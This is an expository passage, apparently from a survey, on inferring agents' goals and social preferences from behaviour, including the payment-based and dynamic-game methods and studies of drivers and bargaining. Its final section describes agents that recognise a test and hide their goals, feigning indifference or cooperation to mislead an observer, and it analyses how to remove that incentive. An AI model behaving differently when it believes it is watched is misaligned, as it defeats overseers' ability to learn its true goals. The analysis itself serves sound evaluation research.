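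Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + [λᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ rₖ(s, aₖ),

where rᵢ is its own reward and the sum runs over the other agents. If every λ is −1, the game is zero-sum. If every λ is n − 1, all the agents have the same reward function. The observer can therefore estimate the relation between goals instead of assuming it. Within a round, an agent can't change what the others receive, so its concern for them shows only in how it affects the next state, as when a cook leaves the oven free for later.

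Watching one group is not enough, even if the observer knows every λ. The agents' own rewards could still differ by amounts that depend on the state, as with the woman walking to the café. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that watching n + 1 agents, each in two different groups, can remove this ambiguity. In a two-player game, three agents are enough if the observer sees all three pairs. The observer can then recover every λ exactly and each agent's own rewards up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter, because the observer only needs to know whether what is good for one agent is good for another.

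The proof works because changing agent A's own rewards can hide a wrong λ for A in one group, but the change that works with partner B fails with partner C. This requires B and C to behave differently enough, since otherwise A's second group adds no information. The proof also assumes that the agents play a softmax equilibrium with a known precision.

The model also assumes that each agent knows what the others want and cares about all of them equally, so no single λ describes a cook who is kind only to friends. It further assumes that an agent's own reward depends only on its own action and the state. Players in the b = 3 game gain from each other's choices, but without a state to carry that benefit, the model could represent the game only with λ = −3, as if the players were spiteful.

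Villin and Dimitrakakis tested several methods on random three-player games with 512 states. Four agents were available, so there were four possible groups of three. Each method received 200 recordings, either split among the groups or all from one group. The table shows the error in the estimates of λ, where 1 is the expected error of random guessing.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
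| Infer policies first, then find rewards that make them nearly optimal | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Compute the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Inverse Q-learning (older method) | Not tested | 0.855 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (older method) | Not tested | 3.313 |

Extra groups greatly improved the first method. The second method did almost as well with one group, perhaps because the simulated agents played exactly the kind of equilibrium it assumes. This method was less reliable in four-player games, where using 5 of the 15 possible groups made inference much easier.

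Another test simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The researchers inferred what the chefs wanted, then replaced one with an AI partner that put a chosen weight on the remaining chef's reward. The error in the remaining chef's results was 0.025 with recordings of all three pairs and 0.330 with the same amount of data from one pair. When the AI used rewards inferred by the older Q-learning method, increasing the weight on the chef's reward did not help the chef and sometimes did harm. An AI designed to help its partner can therefore do harm if it infers the partner's goals incorrectly. None of these tests involved people.

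### Changing the payoffs

Another option is for the observer to pay the agents. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this observer the principal. It assumes only that the agents learn without regret, not that they are in equilibrium or even that they know their own payoffs. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the single best action in hindsight, and "no regret" means that this average per round shrinks towards zero.

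Suppose action A is worth 0.8 to an agent and action B is worth 0.2. If the principal raises the payment for B until the agent switches, the moment of switching may reveal little, because a learning agent responds to its whole history. Zhang and colleagues' principal instead starts by paying 1 for either action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the payment for the other by the same amount. If it plans 200 rounds, each change is 0.05.

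The agent favours A at first, so the payment for A falls. At payments of 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, the agent gets 1.5 whichever it chooses. The payments may overshoot because the agent reacts late, but their averages settle near these values. The difference between the averages, 0.6, is how much the agent prefers A.

This works because the principal is in effect playing a zero-sum game in which it tries to minimise the agent's total reward. Its only equilibrium strategy is to choose payments that exactly cancel the agent's preferences. If the agent has m actions and its total regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the number of rounds sufficient for an error of ε grows in proportion to

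(m³ + C²m²) / ε².

With several agents, the principal studies one at a time while sending each of the others a signal naming an action and paying them well for obeying. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. The number of rounds is a polynomial in M, the number of joint actions, divided by ε², and the total payment grows at the same rate. Any method needs at least C² / (4ε²) rounds, and also at least a number roughly proportional to M times the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each have over a million joint actions, so the procedure is practical only for small games.

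Payments for an agent's own actions reveal only how it compares those actions, so they don't reveal b, for example. To learn b, the principal would have to sell one player some control over the other's choice, an option Zhang and colleagues don't consider. A player with b = 3 would pay up to 3 to make the other choose 1, while a player with b = −1 would pay up to 1 to prevent it.

### Changing the surroundings

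Someone studying an industry usually can't rearrange the firms or pay them, so they have to rely on changes that happen anyway. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out which of these changes help. They consider a firm that repeatedly decides whether to enter a market where it may face rivals.

If a rival is present half the time, a firm that earns 10 alone and 0 against the rival has the same expected profit as one that earns 5 either way. An observer can tell the two firms apart if the rival changes its behaviour. When the rival is present 80% of the time, the first firm expects 2 and the second still expects 5. But even after seeing the rival follow many different policies, the observer can't separate current profit from the value of reaching a good position later. That requires a change in how actions lead to future states, such as a new rule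 that delays entry.

Neither change can replace the other. If there are M market states and B combinations of rivals' actions, and any payoffs are possible, the observer needs at least two sets of rules for how states change, and at least

(M × B − 1) / (M − 1)

different rival policies, rounded up. In the smallest case, with two states, two actions for the firm and two for its rival, there are eight payoffs, or seven unknowns once the observer fixes a constant. Three rival policies under one set of rules give six equations. Adding a second set of rules gives twelve, of which seven are independent.

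Assumptions about payoffs can greatly reduce the number of rival policies needed. With ten rivals that can each be in or out of the market, and ten market states, the formula gives 1,138 policies. If each active rival lowers profit by the same amount, only three policies are needed.

Unlike payments, this approach can reveal how much a firm minds a rival's presence regardless of what the firm itself does. This is possible because the firm can influence how often it meets the rival, as the train passenger could by choosing a carriage.

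However, having enough equations doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Three policies in which the rival enters 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time may provide enough equations, but they are almost identical. Liu and Lin proved that if the rivals' policies differ by about η, the data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/η²ᵈ, where d is the largest number of rivals whose actions jointly matter. With a tenth of the variation, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of one rival and 10,000 times as much for the joint effect of two. More changes in the rules that determine future states don't reduce this requirement.

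Data on American Airlines and Southwest from 241 US routes between 2016 and 2019 show how hard it can be to tell whether one agent's payoffs depend on another's presence. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the route-quarters, so there was little variation to learn from. The confidence interval for even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs was 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. The data were consistent with American ignoring Southwest entirely. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 would take roughly 35 times as much information.

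The method also assumes that the firm's payoffs stay the same while its surroundings change. If two airlines began to collude partway through the data, the observer would wrongly treat their behaviour before and after as evidence about one fixed set of goals.

### Watching agents learn

Agents that have settled into a routine rarely try their worse options. Their behaviour while they are still learning can reveal more, because they change faster when they have more to gain. Suppose A pays 5 more than B under one rule and 8 more under another. At a precision of 2, a settled agent chooses B about once in 22,000 rounds under the first rule and once in 9 million under the second, so 1,000 rounds would look much the same under either. But if an agent starts out indifferent and moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards the true payoffs each round, after one round it chooses A 73% of the time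 under the first rule and 83% under the second.

*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses this idea to recover the hidden rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, such as a platform's bonus formula. The method represents a candidate rule as a neural network and calculates what the rule would have paid each agent in each round for every possible action, given what the others did. It then updates the agents' simulated estimates, calculates the probability of each agent's next action, and adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more likely.

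In simulations with up to 300 agents, the method recovered differences in payoffs with small errors. It did much worse when An and Du gave it the wrong settings for how the agents learned, especially at predicting the agents' behavior in new conditions. After one round of the example above, an agent that learned 1.6 times as fast under the first rule would look just like an agent under the second.

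The method infers a shared payoff rule, not private goals. It assumes that each agent cares only about its own payout, so if a worker gave up a bonus in order to help a colleague, the method would underestimate the bonus. It can show whether a rule gives agents reasons to get in each other's way, but not whether they want each other to do well.

### Measuring concern for others

It is easier to estimate how much people care about others when the observer knows what each outcome is worth to everyone. Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, used a trading game with a known scoring rule. One player proposed an exchange of coloured tiles, and the other accepted or rejected it. Their model predicts the answer from a weighted sum of four factors:

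- the responder's own gain
- the two players' total gain
- how far the responder's final score exceeds the proposer's
- how far the responder's gain exceeds the proposer's.

The model allowed for two types of responder, and its weights were learned from 192 games among 32 people. A program then used the model to make offers to 10 new people.

| Proposer | Total score in 21 games | Offers accepted |
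|---|---|---|
| Program using the learned model | 2,880 | 16 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 |
| Nash bargaining program | 2,400 | 14 |
| Nash equilibrium program | 2,100 | 13 |

In one kind of deal, the responder's score would fall from 170 to 150 and the proposer's would rise from 45 to 70. Responders consistently accepted these deals when the program proposed them, which a desire to maximise their own scores can't explain.

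The learned weights reveal less about motives than the choices do. The total gain plus the responder's advantage in gains equals twice the responder's own gain. Before any rescaling, a responder who weights those two factors equally therefore makes the same choices as a purely selfish one. The model can predict well without showing whether a person is selfish or has both generous and competitive motives.

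Drivers don't have a published scoring rule. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, first learned what drivers value from recordings of a US highway. They then described each driver's concern for another as an angle φ, called social value orientation:

g₁ = cos φ × r₁ + sin φ × r₂,

where r₁ is the driver's own reward, r₂ is the other driver's, and g₁ is what the driver maximises. At 0° a driver is selfish, at 45° they value both rewards equally, and at −45° they benefit from the other's loss. The program predicts a path for each possible angle and favours the angle whose path best matches the real one. The table shows the prediction error over 92 merges, relative to a model in which each driver expects the others simply to keep to their lanes.

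| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't expect others to react | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to one another, all selfish | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The full improvement is about 25%, but some of it comes from modelling how drivers respond to one another. Estimating the angle reduced the error by about 20% compared with a version of the same model that assumes drivers are selfish.

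The estimates were reliable only when the drivers affected each other. In a simulated merge, the program misjudged the other driver's angle while the cars had little interaction, quickly estimated it correctly once one car was running out of lane, and misjudged it again afterwards. In one real merge, a driver seemed selfish, then considerate while dropping back to make room, then selfish again within seconds. The driver's concern for the other may have changed, or the driver may have noticed the other car late. A more recent prediction method, *SocialTraj* (2025), assumes that a driver's orientation is stable over short periods.

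*SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes two further criticisms of using a single angle. The angle doesn't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anyone, including themselves. Drivers also usually can't see where others want to go, so they can care about another driver's apparent safety and comfort but not their destination.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may behave differently if it knows that someone is testing it. Gal and colleagues let participants believe that every partner was human, because they expected people to act differently if they knew that some partners were programs.

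The problem is worse when an agent has a reason to hide its goals. In the two-box game, two correct hints made the observer about 99% sure that the agent was a partner, provided the agent never changed its behaviour. But if 80% of rivals would give correct hints throughout a test, even ten correct hints would raise the probability that the agent is a partner only from 50% to about 56%.

Paying the agents doesn't solve this. The agent that prefers A by 0.6 could alternate between A and B, which would keep both payments close to 1. It would appear indifferent and still earn an average of about 1.5 per round, the same as if it let the principal learn its preference. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this agent, because it would have earned more by always choosing A at the payments it was offered. But an agent that understands the procedure knows the payment for A would have fallen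 if it had always chosen A.

Observers can avoid alerting agents by using changes that happen naturally, such as staff working different shifts, but such changes may reveal little, as the airline data show. Observers can also remove the incentive to pretend. Suppose the two-box game has one test round with a prize worth S, followed by one round with a prize worth L, and the observer trusts the result of the test. A rival who gives a correct hint in the test loses S and then gains L by misleading the observer. A rival who misleads the observer in the test gains S and then loses L, because the observer does the opposite of what the rival suggests. A rival therefore benefits from pretending to be a partner only if L is greater than S. To deter this, the observer has to risk at least as much in the test as it hopes to protect later.
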